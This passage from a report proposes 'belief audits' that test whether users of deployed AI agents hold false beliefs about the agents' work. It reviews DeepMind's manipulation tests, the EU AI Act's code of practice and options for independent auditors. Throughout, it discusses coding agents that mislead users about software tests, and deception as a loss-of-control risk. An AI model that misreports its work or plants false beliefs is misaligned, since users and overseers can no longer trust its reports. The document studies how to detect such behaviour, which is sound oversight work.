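The flagged tasks contribute 4 of the 16 percentage points, so the classifier finds only one misled user in four, although it is right about most of the tasks it flags. An operator who checked only the flagged tasks would never learn how many misled users it misses. The one-in-four figure becomes outdated when the agent changes, so the auditor has to repeat the check with each major version.

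### What laboratories test and publish

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, includes "critical capability levels" at which a model could become dangerous without extra protection. According to King, the company has added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company bases its manipulation tests of models including Gemini 3 Pro on the experiments with 10,101 people described earlier, and has published the materials so that others can repeat them.

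This is the clearest case of a laboratory using people's own answers in safety testing. But the threshold concerns what a model could do if misused, while a belief audit measures what an agent does in ordinary use. King also cautions that behaviour in these controlled experiments may not predict real-world behaviour.

Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, OpenAI's study with MIT, and DeepMind's experiments together contain most of the parts of a belief audit: random samples of real use, surveys linked to logs, and comparison groups. None of them checked users' stated beliefs about a deployed agent's work against the facts.

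### What European rules require

According to Verdict, the European Union's AI Act treats tools for manipulating behaviour as an unacceptable risk. The Act bans them only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so the ban would rarely cover a misleading report about software tests.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they meet the Act's requirements, is more relevant. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that following the code creates no legal presumption of compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models, along with a statement by the people who led the drafting. They assumed that this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

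Companies that sign this chapter agree to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code defines this as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A coding agent that misleads its users about tests probably falls outside this definition. It fits better under loss of control, another of the four risks, and the code lists deception as a possible source of that risk. The code's definition of deception includes "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition doesn't mention intent, so a belief audit could provide direct evidence of deception in this sense.

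Signatories also have to keep monitoring their models after release. The code's examples include collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and supporting independent research into a model's effects. Its suggested methods for gathering background information about a risk include interviews and surveys on how models affect people. A belief audit would fit easily among these methods, but a company can follow the code without asking users any factual questions.

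### Who could audit from outside

The code requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' written reasoning where it is available, and to versions with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Companies may not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission. They also can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

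All of this access is to models, but a belief audit needs access to users, which current arrangements for outside testing don't usually provide. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay, with API access to the model and some information from the company. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Those terms may be adequate for testing how well a model does research, but they would not let an evaluator find out what any user believes.

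An independent belief auditor would need the following:

- a complete list of finished tasks to draw from, so that the company can't choose which ones the auditor sees
- logs recorded by the system rather than written by the agent, for users who have agreed to this
- a way to put questions to those users within hours of the task
- the right to publish the results without the company's approval.

Evaluation organisations such as METR or Transluce could run these audits if developers gave them access, and a regulator could press developers to do so. Academic researchers could instead recruit users willing to share their own logs, though volunteers may be more careful than other users.

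Businesses that use coding agents may be in the best position to start belief audits. A company with 500 developers already has its own code, many of the logs and a way to reach everyone who reads the agent's reports, so it may not need help from the company that built the agent. It should hire someone from outside to ask the questions and withhold individual answers from managers. One company's results would be weak evidence about other users, but several companies could use the same questions and pool their answers.
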